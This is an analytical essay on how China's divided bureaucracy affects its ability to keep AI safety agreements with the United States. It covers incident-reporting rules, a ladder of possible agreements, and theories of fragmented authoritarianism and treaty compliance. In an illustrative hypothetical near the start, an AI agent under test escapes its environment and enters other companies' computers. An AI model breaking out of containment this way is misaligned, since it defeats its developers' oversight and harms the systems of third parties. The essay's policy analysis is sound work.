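# Fragmented Authority in China and the Prospects for AI Safety Agreements

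## How China is governed and what an AI safety agreement would ask of it

An AI safety agreement is any commitment between states to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence, such as a hotline for incidents or a limit on the size of the models anyone may train. China matters to such agreements because Chinese and American companies build most of the world's strongest models. The Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, together called the party-state, divide authority over AI among Party commissions, ministries, the security services, the armed forces and local governments. Observers disagree about how much this division matters to a foreign partner. Some think it would keep Beijing from carrying out what it signed. Others think Xi Jinping, the Party's leader since 2012, has centralised power enough to have almost any decision carried out. Still others think the Chinese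 and American governments trust each other too little, or want an agreement too little, for China's administrative structure to be the deciding factor.

China could make a modest promise to tell the United States about serious AI incidents. Suppose a company in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province and home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets out of its test environment and into other companies' computers. Who would have to do what for China to keep its promise?

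The closest existing procedure is probably the one for reporting cybersecurity incidents. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator and lead author of the country's binding AI rules, issued it on 11 September 2025. It covers domestic and foreign companies that build or operate networks, according to China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*. Under the timetable in the law firm Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), an ordinary company has four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator about any incident graded "relatively major" or above. The provincial regulator then has one hour to tell the national CAC, but only if the incident is at least "major", the next grade up, so the rule doesn't require Zhejiang's regulator, for example, to pass on a report of a "relatively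 major" incident.

Other victims follow different reporting procedures. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the department that oversees them. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), a central government agency first tells its own cybersecurity department, which then has an hour to inform the CAC. If a crime is suspected, the incident must also be reported to the local police, according to DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025).

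So the news should reach Beijing within about five hours of the company noticing, but it could get stuck at several points. The engineers might treat the escape as a bug. Managers or the provincial office might give it a low grade. In Beijing, the CAC would have to decide whether the event fell under the promise to Washington, and some body would have to send the message, perhaps over the objections of the security services. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese text that announced an incident channel in September 2026, names no body to run the channel. The measures also deal only with cybersecurity incidents, so if testers found that a model could help design a pathogen, but it had not touched anyone's network, the finding might trigger no report.

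### The Party, the government and the army

The Party makes decisions and the government administers them, though the line between the two is blurry. The Politburo Standing Committee, seven people including Xi, sits at the top, within a wider Politburo of about two dozen. Below them, Party commissions made up of senior leaders set direction for individual policy fields and rank above the ministries. Each commission has an office for its daily work, which is sometimes a government agency under another name. For example, the analyst Matt Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the CAC serves as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now.

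The government proper is the State Council, a cabinet under the premier, with the ministries below it. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, describe three tiers of AI policy. The State Council issues broad plans, which they compare to wish lists. Ministries have considerable freedom in how they turn the plans into regulations and guidelines. Provinces then write their own implementing measures. In their reading, neither Xi nor the Party seems to intervene directly in the specifics. Sheehan gives the Party commissions more weight, as the place where real political power lies, but agrees that the ministries, the CAC and the planning commission have written almost all of the AI regulations. For a foreign negotiator, both accounts imply that a handful of leaders can commit China, but that other people will write the rules Chinese companies have to obey.

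Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments below the centre, and prefectures, counties and townships below those. Each has its own Party committee, whose secretary outranks the governor or mayor. These governments also act on their own initiative, for example by offering AI companies cheap land, tax relief and start-up capital. Qiao-Franco and van Beek count 17 national AI pilot zones in which companies and research institutes may sidestep certain regulations.

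The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and the State Council's ministries cannot command them. If the runaway agent had come from a military laboratory, the CAC would have no authority to demand a report. The September 2026 text also separates civilian and military matters. It includes the AI dialogue and the incident channel in its numbered list of outcomes, but puts a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries after the list, as a matter for the militaries.

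### Rank and the two lines of authority

Every office in this system has a rank, and no office can give binding orders to another of equal rank. Ministries and provinces have the same rank. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) can write regulations that bind companies in Zhejiang, but it cannot order Zhejiang's governor to send inspectors to enforce them. At a lower level, *Local Governance in China* gives the example of a provincial environmental bureau that has no power over a prefecture government in its own province because the two belong to different hierarchies. State companies have ranks too, and the three big state telecoms operators, which own many of the country's data centres, outrank any provincial department that might want to inspect them.

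When two bodies of equal rank disagree, they can appeal to a shared superior, such as a vice-premier or a Party commission. More often they bargain. Ministries draft rules together and co-sign them, which Qiao-Franco and van Beek consider essential for winning other ministries' support. Influence also depends on more than formal rank. The Party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai normally sit on the Politburo, which puts them above most ministers, and Sheehan draws the CAC and the planning commission slightly higher than the other ministries because they have gained influence on AI.

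A local office has two superiors. One is the same kind of office a level up, part of a vertical line of authority (*tiao*) that runs to Beijing. The other is the government and Party committee of its own area, which form the horizontal line (*kuai*).

Zhejiang's internet regulator shows how this works. Along the vertical line, the CAC in Beijing gives it the rules, the incident grades and the one-hour deadline. Along the horizontal line, it belongs to Zhejiang's Party committee, which picks its director and funds its staff. When the Hangzhou company reports its runaway agent, the regulator has to grade the incident. If it chooses "major", inspectors may arrive from Beijing and suspend a product the province is counting on for growth. The director's next promotion depends partly on provincial leaders who want that growth, so the director has a reason to choose the lower grade. But the vertical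 line in this field leads up to Cai Qi, and a director who buries an incident that Beijing later discovers is in worse trouble.

Which line of authority prevails is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by policy field. Beijing can also change the balance. Local environmental bureaus answered to the same two superiors until well into the 2016–20 five-year plan, when the central government began moving them towards vertical control.

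### A ladder of possible agreements

Three terms come up in nearly every proposal. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability. Compute means the chips and data centres developers need to train and run models. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

The possible agreements can be roughly ranked by how much they would limit what China can build and use, starting with those that would set no limits.

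| Rung | What has to happen inside China | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks | Officials settle on a common position and a delegation | About six central bodies; no company or province |
| 2. Incident notification | A company detects, grades and reports an incident; officials pass it up, then abroad | At least four: the company, the provincial regulator, the CAC and whoever runs the channel. Often police and state security too |
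| 3. Declaration of restraint | Leaders make a pledge and order their subordinates to follow it | For a military pledge, the top leadership and one chain of command |
| 4. Shared testing practice | Testing bodies get permission to show foreigners their methods | Perhaps three to six central bodies, with their laboratories |
| 5. Testing required before release | Regulators write a rule and a technical standard, laboratories test, and someone blocks a model that fails | Three or more central bodies, provincial offices, laboratories and every frontier developer |
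| 6. Limits on training or compute | Officials count chips, find out who is using them and for what, and stop any training run over the limit | Perhaps ten central bodies, all 31 provincial-level governments, the owners of data centres and the armed forces |

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold an AI dialogue and open an incident channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Their September summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and neither government had announced a requirement to test models before release or a limit on training.

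The counts in the right-hand column are rough, and they do not rise steadily. Talks need several ministries, but each has to do little. China's delegation to the 2024 dialogue with the United States drew on six bodies: the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the planning commission, the CAC, MIIT and the Party's foreign affairs commission. The main danger with talks is that the wrong people attend. According to Sheehan, the officials best placed to deal with Americans often lack power at home, while powerful officials often don't have the experience or inclination to deal with them.

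Notification is harder than it looks because it is the lowest rung that depends on a company and a province. It also involves the security services. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the two governments proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security. Those are the incidents a security service would most want to keep quiet. Verification is also weak, because if no message comes, Washington cannot easily tell whether nothing happened, Zhejiang withheld the report, or Beijing chose not to pass it on.

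A declaration of restraint requires much less cooperation. Xi could carry out a pledge about weapons by giving an order through the Central Military Commission, and no ministry or province would have to act. But a foreign government has almost no way to see whether he gave the order. The Chinese account of the November meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

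Sharing testing practice means showing the other side how one evaluates a model, without necessarily handing over results. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that, before the November summit, Bessent said the US side expected such an exchange. No Chinese company would have to change what it does. But China's testers answer to several agencies. The CAC has its own standards and emergency-response bodies, MIIT has a research academy, and the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, is involved in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. Each might need higher-level approval to discuss its methods, and the Ministry of State Security seems unlikely to get it.

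Required testing has a precedent in China, where public generative AI services must already pass a registration and security assessment, known as filing, before launch. Filing grew out of an earlier registry for algorithms. Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) describes how developers had to tell that registry which data they trained on and submit an assessment of their own security. The same paper lists the bodies that signed each document, which gives some idea of how many ministries a testing rule needs. Four bodies issued the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms and three issued the 2022 regulation on synthetic media, while nine signed a softer guidance document in 2021.

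Two things limit how useful filing could be for a safety agreement. For most of its history, the CAC tested models mainly for political content, and it began to look at dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks only in the last couple of years. Filing also applies only to services offered to the public, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it only in-house without the CAC ever testing it.

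Sheehan also doubts that either country will adopt safety measures because the other has promised to, and expects the most important steps to be domestic ones. If he is right, a Chinese promise on required testing would mostly record what Beijing had already decided to do for its own reasons. That would make the promise easier for Beijing to keep but less valuable to Washington than it appears.

Limits on training or compute need by far the most cooperation. The planning commission helps lead the expansion of the country's computing network, but state telecoms operators, private cloud companies and local governments own or host the machines, and the armed forces have their own. Whoever enforced a limit would have to know what all those chips were doing while a training run was still under way. Some of the chips are outside China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict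 Chinese customers' access to overseas data centres where they can rent advanced chips, AsiaOne reported. A provincial inspector could not enter those centres, so a Chinese limit would have to apply to the customers renting chips as well as to data centres.

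## What theory says about divided authority and promises to other states

The higher rungs of that ladder require many bodies to work together, though none can give the others orders. Political scientists have studied this feature of Chinese government since the 1980s, mostly in connection with dams, oil and budgets. Other scholars, thinking of democracies and the Soviet Union, asked why governments break promises to each other. Neither group was thinking about AI, but together they offer fairly specific reasons why a Chinese promise might fail, and some ways for outsiders to tell which reason was responsible.

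### Fragmented authoritarianism

Fragmented authoritarianism is the theory that policy in China, below the top leadership, results from bargaining among bodies that cannot command one another. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed it in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a book mainly about energy. Their cases included the opening of offshore oil to foreign companies and the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze. Planners had discussed the dam since the 1950s, but the national legislature didn't approve construction until 1992. Provinces downstream stood to gain flood protection, while Sichuan, upstream, would lose land and have to resettle the people living on it.

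Lieberthal restated the theory in the introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992). Suppose, for example, that the CAC drafts a rule requiring every company to test frontier AI models before release. MIIT is responsible for industrial standards, the planning commission for growth, and the science ministry for research. None of the four outranks the others, so the CAC needs the consent of the other three. Each of them also has something else the CAC needs, such as laboratories, money or data.

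So the CAC makes concessions. It exempts models that companies use only in-house, lets companies choose their own tests, or delays the start date. The resulting rule is late, weak, or so vague that each ministry can interpret it in its own way. If the CAC instead appeals to a shared superior, it may win formally, but that superior depends on the same ministries for information about the problem and to carry out the rule.

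Lieberthal thought the reforms of the 1980s had fragmented authority further. Ministries and local governments had acquired money from outside the central budget, so they had less need to do what Beijing wanted. Leaders purged and demoted fewer officials for backing the losing side of an argument, which made officials bolder. Leaders also asked for more feasibility studies, which gave every agency a reason to gather evidence for the projects it favoured.

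The theory allows for powerful top leaders. In the late 1980s, hardly anyone questioned their right to make any decision they liked. Lieberthal found that authority was most fragmented in the middle, between the ministries and the provinces, and highly concentrated above and below that level.

The evidence behind the theory was also lopsided. Lieberthal sorted the Chinese state into six clusters: economic agencies, propaganda and education, personnel, the civilian security services, the military, and the Party's territorial committees. Foreign scholars had done nearly all their interviewing in the economic cluster, and nobody had regular access to ministers or anyone above them. The contributors who looked elsewhere found less bargaining. Jonathan Pollack described the army as an internal empire run largely through personal ties. Melanie Manion studied a policy for retiring elderly officials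 and found that the people who had to carry it out ignored orders that were vague or flexible. No contributor could study the civilian security services, which are the most likely opponents of an AI incident channel.

Lieberthal concluded that government bodies tend to bargain when tangible resources are at stake, each side needs the other, and the rules are neither fixed nor clear. A limit on compute probably meets all these conditions, because chips are valuable, Beijing needs the provinces that host them, and nobody has settled who may inspect what. A pledge about military AI meets almost none of them.

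Andrew Mertha argued in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009) that the rules of policymaking in China had stayed much the same while more people had learned to use them. He compared three disputes over hydropower. In one, officials presented a project at Yangliuhu as part of developing China's west. Opponents recast it as a threat to Dujiangyan, an irrigation system some 2,000 years old. This made the dispute about cultural heritage, which gave the Cultural Relics Bureau, and through it the Ministry of Culture, a legitimate reason to join in.

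The newcomers Mertha described were officials from agencies at the edge of an issue, journalists, and the staff of non-governmental organisations. The Party has since restricted journalists and campaigners much more tightly, so part of Mertha's revision may be out of date. Mertha also observed that officials seek out experts when problems change faster than their own agencies can follow, and this may still hold. An AI scientist who persuades an agency that model testing is part of its job could win an agreement a new supporter, but the agency could also become another body able to veto it.

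Fragmentation differs from decentralisation, though people often confuse them. Decentralisation means handing power down from Beijing to provinces and cities, but under fragmentation even two central bodies, such as the CAC and the Ministry of State Security, can block each other. Fragmentation also differs from factional rivalry. Factions are groups of leaders competing for power, and they change as people rise and fall, whereas a ministry's interests usually outlast its minister. Whoever runs the Ministry of State Security, for example, will probably want to keep secrets. China is also far from pluralist, since no ministry or province has a recognised right to act independently, and leaders can merge or abolish any of them.

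These distinctions affect what would fix the problem. Even if Beijing took every power over AI away from the provinces, or Xi removed every rival, half a dozen ministries could still disagree over who reports what.

### Has Xi put an end to it?

Lieberthal was describing China in the 1980s, and Xi has since tried to remove many of the conditions that fragmented authority then. The Japan Forum on International Relations, a Tokyo think tank, notes that scholars widely accepted the theory at least until the time of Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor. *China's Governance in the New Era of Xi Jinping* describes Xi's goal as "fused authoritarianism" and traces its inspiration to the Mao period.

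One of Xi's tools is the Party commission. In the 1980s, unpublicised "leading groups", usually headed by a member of the Politburo, already coordinated clusters of ministries. In 2018 Xi turned several such groups into formal commissions, and he has chaired many of these bodies himself. Members of the Politburo Standing Committee used to oversee one policy area each, according to China Focus, and Xi's control of the coordinating bodies ended that arrangement.

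The other tool is discipline. Party inspectors have investigated millions of officials since 2012. Lieberthal listed the decline of coercion as one cause of bargaining, so by his account the return of coercion should have reduced bargaining.

In *China's AI Development Trajectory* (2025), Adam Bartley applies the argument to AI. He thinks Beijing has "securitised" the technology, meaning that leaders now treat it as a matter of national security and have tightened central control accordingly. China's 2017 AI plan urged local governments to build up AI industries, and they took this as permission to compete with one another. The results in chips were poor. China had aimed to make 70% of its semiconductors by 2025, but estimates in 2024 put the share at 30%. Local subsidies couldn't make up for the advanced chips that the United States had cut off, and from about 2022 the central government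 took over more of the coordination.

Bartley calls the result a hybrid in which some fragmentation remains, with vertical control over technologies that Beijing considers vital and looser arrangements where growth and markets matter most. Even this may overstate the change. Some of the evidence comes from official documents that call for better coordination, which show what Beijing wanted but not necessarily what it got. Bartley also cites a July 2025 speech in which Xi attacked local governments for reckless investment in strategic industries, which suggests that Beijing's control over them was still incomplete.

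Securitisation probably helps Beijing direct money and companies towards building chips. But it may hinder a channel for telling foreigners about accidents, because it gives the security services a stronger claim to a say in what information leaves the country.

Taylor and Garlick, in *Beyond Fragmentation*, prefer the term "flexible authoritarianism". In their view, companies and agencies may innovate and seek profit within limits set by the centre, and what looks like disobedience is often behaviour that Beijing has chosen to tolerate. This is hard to refute, because almost any local behaviour that goes unpunished fits it. But it does raise the useful question of what happens to a body that exceeds those limits.

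Defenders of the older theory can fairly reply that they always placed fragmentation below the top leadership, so evidence that Xi is powerful doesn't count against them. An essay in The Diplomat (2023) argues that Xi cannot escape the bureaucracy's divisions because he relies on it to implement policy. Andrew Walder's chapter in Lieberthal and Lampton's volume also supports their reply. Walder studied how Chinese cities and their enterprises settled who paid what, and found that unclear rules and distorted prices were enough to cause plenty of haggling, even though the cities' budgetary power was concentrated.

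Centralisation may even create new problems. Lieberthal warned that if a more centralised system produced less information, lower levels of government could regain some freedom by manipulating what leaders heard. Officials are more likely to do this if they fear punishment. Zhejiang's internet regulator, for example, already has a reason to rate a runaway AI agent as less serious than it is, and would have another if it expected Beijing to punish whoever was in charge at the time.

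Divided authority also slows decisions. If only Xi or Cai Qi can settle a dispute between the CAC and the Ministry of State Security, the dispute has to wait until one of them gets to it. Officials who fear blame have a reason to send up decisions they could have made themselves, which makes the wait longer.

Xi can probably get almost any single decision carried out if he keeps watching it. That would be enough for a declaration of restraint, but it would help much less with an agreement that requires officials to grade incidents, test models or count chips every week for years.

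### Two tables

When Beijing makes a promise to a foreign government, that government has to judge in advance what Beijing will be able to deliver. The standard way of thinking about this comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam.

Putnam (1988) compared diplomacy to a game in which a leader negotiates at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with the people at home whose support the deal needs. These may be legislators, ministries, trade unions or generals. Putnam used "ratification" for any domestic process, formal or informal, that a deal has to get through. If unions refuse to go along with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund, ratification has failed, even if parliament approved the programme. The process need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying a naval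 treaty.

A government's win-set is the set of agreements that its domestic players would accept. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. A large win-set therefore makes agreement more likely, but it also weakens a negotiator, because the other side knows it can press for more concessions. A negotiator with a small win-set can resist concessions by claiming, truthfully or not, that domestic players would reject them.

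Putnam thought dictatorships would find it harder to claim that domestic opposition limits what they can concede. If so, China's diplomats may have few deals they can accept because the security services object, yet fail to convince Americans of this, since Americans assume that Xi could overrule anyone. Americans also have some reason for doubt, because Beijing has a motive to exaggerate its divisions when it wants better terms.

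Putnam also distinguished two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a government that could keep its word breaks it because it expects to gain. In involuntary defection, a government breaks the agreement because it cannot make others at home comply. For example, American negotiators once agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change. Similarly, Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, made Richard Nixon a promise about textiles that he could not keep. The two kinds of defection can look identical from abroad, and a government that has cheated on purpose will be tempted to claim that it was unable to comply.

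Division at home can increase the number of deals a country is able to approve. Putnam imagined a country choosing among deal A, deal B and no deal. If 45% of the players would accept only A, 45% only B, and 10% either, each deal beats no deal by 55 to 45. If instead 90% would accept only A and 10% either, B loses to no deal and only A can pass.

But this result depends on majority voting. If every group has a veto, the divided country can accept neither deal, while the more united one can still accept A. Chinese ministries of equal rank can each hold up the others, so they are much closer to the veto case. Putnam's optimistic conclusion about divided governments probably doesn't apply to them, at least until a leader steps in.

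### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the real bodies may hold quite different views. Suppose China and another state are negotiating over how much to tell each other about AI incidents, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything, including technical logs). The MFA, China's foreign ministry, would accept anything up to 8, the CAC up to 6, and a security ministry up to 3. Each body would rather have no agreement than one above its limit. The other state thinks anything below 4 is worthless.

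If all three Chinese bodies must agree, the Chinese win-set runs from 0 to 3 and the other state's from 4 to 10. They don't overlap, so there is no deal, even though two of the three Chinese bodies would have accepted a 5.

Now suppose the leader imposes 5. The MFA and the CAC do not object, the security ministry cannot refuse openly, and both states sign. But the security ministry holds the data on incidents, and it releases only 3. This is involuntary defection. The other state gets less than it was promised and less than the minimum it wanted, while the leader may believe that China is complying.

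| How China decides | Who holds the data | What China signs | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bodies must agree | Any of them | Nothing | Nothing |
| Any two of the three must agree | CAC | Something from 4 to 6 | What it signed |
| The leader imposes 5 | Security ministry | 5 | 3 |
| The leader imposes 5 | CAC | 5 | 5 |

In both of the last two rows, centralisation leads to a signed agreement. The rows differ only in which body holds the data, and that determines whether the other state receives what it was promised. A foreign negotiator might therefore learn more by asking who holds the data than by asking who supports the deal.

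The leader can punish the security ministry for holding back information only after finding out. The ministry will hold back as long as the penalty, multiplied by the chance of discovery, is smaller than the harm it sees in releasing the rest. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times that harm to deter it. The chance may well be low, because the leader probably learns about such incidents from the ministry itself.

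The negotiators could also have companies report to the CAC first, which moves the deal from the third row of the table to the fourth. Or they could offer the security ministry something it wants, such as warnings about cyberattacks on China, in the hope of raising its limit from 3 to 4. Putnam argued more generally that a concession helps ratification when it wins over players who might block the deal, and that its total value to the country matters much less. An American offer that pleased the MFA would not help here, because the MFA was already in favour.

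All of this makes the strong assumption that the other state knows roughly where the Chinese bodies stand. If negotiators knew each other's win-sets for certain, they would never sign a deal that was bound to fail at home, but in practice they have to guess. Putnam found that negotiators at the 1978 Bonn economic summit were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries, even though those countries were allied democracies with a free press.

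### Does China behave like this abroad?

Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri think something like this happens regularly. Their book *Fractured China* (2021) applies fragmented authoritarianism to foreign policy. They argue that power has spread sideways among agencies and downwards to local governments, and that bodies whose jobs were purely domestic have acquired business abroad. According to Tim Summers's review of the book, an agency may then influence the national guidelines, interpret them to suit itself, or ignore them. The invented security ministry influences them when it holds out for 3 and ignores them when it releases 3 after the leader has ordered 5.

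Jones and Hameiri's book draws on about a hundred interviews and three cases: the South China Sea, security along the Mekong, and development finance. They attribute China's mixture of charm and aggression in the South China Sea to institutions with different aims. The foreign ministry wants stability, the oil companies want profit, and the navy wants resources. Summers finds this case convincing, and considers it a hard test because the leadership cares so much about the area.

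UnHerd's *The myth of monolithic China* (2021) describes how a county government in Guangxi, in southern China, dealt with local unemployment by sending tens of thousands of small-scale gold miners to Ghana. This led to a popular backlash against the Chinese and a crackdown by Ghana's government. According to UnHerd, China's foreign ministry often does not know what other Chinese agencies are doing until a crisis like this breaks out.

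Beijing had not promised to keep miners out of Ghana, so that case shows poor coordination rather than a broken promise. The same caution applies to much of the "Fractured China" argument, which shows that Chinese bodies pursue their own interests where the centre has given loose guidance. An AI safety agreement would be an explicit commitment by the leadership, so agencies might take it more seriously, though its text could easily be loose as well.

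Jones and Hameiri anticipated the objection that Xi has changed everything. They accept that he has tried to improve coordination, but say the effort had not fully worked when they wrote. Opponents such as Rush Doshi look at different evidence. His *The Long Game* uses the central leadership's own documents to argue that China has followed one strategy for decades. China could have both a strategy and bureaucratic quarrels, and which one researchers find will tend to depend on whether they read central documents or interview agency officials.

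### Why states break agreements

If a Chinese promise fails, the other state could offer help or threaten to retaliate. Treaty scholars argued at length in the 1990s about which of these a state should do.

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They blamed most failures on ambiguous wording, governments' lack of capacity to do what they promised, and the time that large social and economic changes take. They admitted that nobody could prove a general tendency to comply, but they adopted it as a working assumption because it drew attention to practical remedies, such as clearer texts, technical help and ways of settling disputes.

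Their point about capacity also applies to the ladder of AI agreements. Any government, however weak, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only states run such tests. To cut sulphur emissions, a state has to pass laws, write regulations and enforce them, because the sulphur comes from people running power stations and driving cars. A declaration of restraint on military AI resembles the test ban, while a limit on training runs resembles the sulphur treaty.

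Even a duty to report can exceed a state's capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully met their duty to report how much of these chemicals they used. Most of those that failed to report were developing countries that lacked the technical means. China in 2026 has far more technical skill than they did, but an incident channel would also require judgments that no state has much practice making.

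Ambiguity may be the more serious danger. Chayes and Chayes describe how negotiators hide a disagreement behind words that each side can read as it likes. If an agreement doesn't define a serious AI incident, for example, the Chinese bodies will have to decide what counts as one, and the theory of fragmented authoritarianism suggests that they will bargain about it.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that states' good record of complying with treaties is misleading. States may comply with most treaties because they sign treaties that ask for little. The paper compares this to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to orchestra rehearsals have harmed the music. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, finds about equally few in both, and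 concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district have probably switched to easier pieces.

The three authors called the missing variable "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. They argued that deeper treaties need stronger punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each side answers cheating with two periods of punishment, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much the countries care about the future, but the finding that deeper treaties need stronger punishments does not.

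Downs and colleagues also cited violations that neither confusion nor incapacity could excuse. A naval treaty of the 1920s let the United States convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two of the American ships displaced nearly 36,000. Japan broke the rules more seriously and often in secret. A navy has a single chain of command, so fragmentation can't have been the main cause. Some evidence points the other way. Downs and colleagues acknowledged that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, though they attributed this to the collapse of the Soviet system.

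The dispute between the two schools has since died down, according to a later review by Simmons, partly because researchers turned to measurement. But states write treaties for a purpose, so when they comply, it is hard to tell how much is due to the treaty and how much to the purpose behind it.

For China the two explanations may overlap. Foreign retaliation falls on the leadership, which wants to trade and to avoid a crisis, but the security ministry that withheld the data may hardly feel it. Threats would then work only if the leadership could identify who was responsible and put pressure on them. Help is also limited, because training won't make an official release information he prefers to keep. A foreign government that can't tell which kind of failure it faces might do best to ask for an explanation and for access, and wait for the answer before making threats.

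### Predictions

If divided authority is the main obstacle, China would be better at keeping promises that a single chain of command can carry out, and worse at keeping those that depend on provinces and companies, even when its leaders clearly wanted the result. Officials would ignore vague orders more often than detailed ones. Signs of trouble would also appear before signing, such as a delegation that lacks an important ministry or a text that does not specify the responsible body.

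If Xi has largely overcome the problem, the gap between what the centre orders and what officials or firms do (the implementation gap) should have narrowed since 2012, including in ordinary administration. If the gap closes only when Beijing overrides routine for a few months during an enforcement campaign, and then opens again, that would better support the older theory. Officials should also report information upwards more reliably than they used to, even when it embarrasses their own province.

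If trust or will matters more than divided authority, China's compliance should depend on its interests. China would keep agreements that required little sacrifice, even when dozens of bodies had to act, and would break agreements that required a lot, even when a single ministry could have carried them out. Talks would stall or restart as relations between Beijing and Washington changed, even though the Chinese bureaucracy stayed much the same. The United States should show a similar pattern, since nothing in this explanation is specific to China.

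A foreign partner may learn more from Beijing's response to a breach than from the breach itself. A government that broke an agreement involuntarily should be surprised, then discipline the people responsible and change whatever let it happen, whereas one that cheated on purpose is more likely to deny the facts or argue about definitions. A cheating government could also punish a few officials for show, so the partner would still need to check whether the violations had stopped.

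## Measured gaps between central orders and local practice

Beijing's own reports don't reliably show how large the implementation gap is, because the officials who carry out an order usually also report how well they did it. Air pollution is an exception because satellites and foreign embassies can measure it without Chinese officials' help. Economists have compared these independent readings with the figures that cities and power plants reported. Their newest data end in 2020, and nobody seems to have anything similar for AI.

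### Which orders officials carry out

Local officials receive more orders than they can carry out, so they choose which to follow. O'Brien and Li (1999) called this selective implementation. Their paper, *Selective policy implementation in rural China*, found that officials pressed villagers to pay their taxes, cremate their dead and practise birth control, but ignored central rules against taking too much from villagers or coercing them. All of these orders came from Beijing, but superiors could easily count tax receipts and births, while coercion was much harder to measure.

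One explanation for the gap between central orders and local practice is the way the Party manages its officials. Each level of government supervises the leaders one level down and judges them largely by a list of targets, some of which matter much more to superiors than others. According to *State Capacity and Local Agent Control*, which draws on some 150 interviews in Jiangsu, Shandong and Zhejiang, this system gives officials a reason to complete the priority tasks but little reason to complete the rest.

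The sociologist Zhou Xueguang studied what happens when inspectors visit local governments. If a county fails an inspection, the city above it looks bad too, so the city has a reason to help the county hide its problems. Zhou called this collusion among local governments and thought it was a normal product of the system. O'Brien inferred from Zhou's argument that Beijing announces an impossibly wide range of policies and that its rule depends on officials ignoring many of them.

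If that is right, an order that nobody obeys doesn't always mean that Beijing has lost control, because it may never have expected obedience. Sometimes, though, local governments go further than Beijing will accept. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023) describes one such case. In March 2015, Beijing let provinces approve the environmental assessments of new coal projects. Provinces across the country rushed to approve them, to get cheap power and growth, until the central government ordered a halt.

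### Blue-sky days

Beijing set cities a clean-air target based on "blue-sky days", when an official pollution index was 100 or below. Between 2006 and 2010, a city with automated monitors could earn up to 20 points for air quality in an annual environmental ranking. It got no points if fewer than 30% of the year's days were blue-sky days and all 20 if more than 85% were. Between those thresholds, the score rose linearly, so a city with 74% got 16 points and each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point.

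An official could therefore avoid the small loss from a day at 101 by changing one number. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs of such changes in confidential daily data from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. Pollution depends on wind and on thousands of chimneys and cars, so no official can control it precisely, and unaltered data should contain about as many days just above the cut-off as just below it.

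In about half the cities, there were suspiciously few days just above the cut-off for PM10, the airborne particles that caused most of the missed blue-sky days. The pattern appeared in Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing but not in Shanghai. It also did not appear for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely caused a city to miss a blue-sky day. Cheating wouldn't have been hard. The rules required only 12 hours of valid PM10 readings a day, so a city could throw out the worst hours and blame faulty equipment.

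Cities sometimes closed factories for a few days to meet their targets, which did clean the air. Ghanem and Zhang argue that closures would increase the number of days somewhere below the cut-off but would be unlikely to cause a sudden break exactly at it. Their test would not detect a city that subtracted the same amount from its readings every day, so it suggests that false reporting was common but doesn't measure how large it was.

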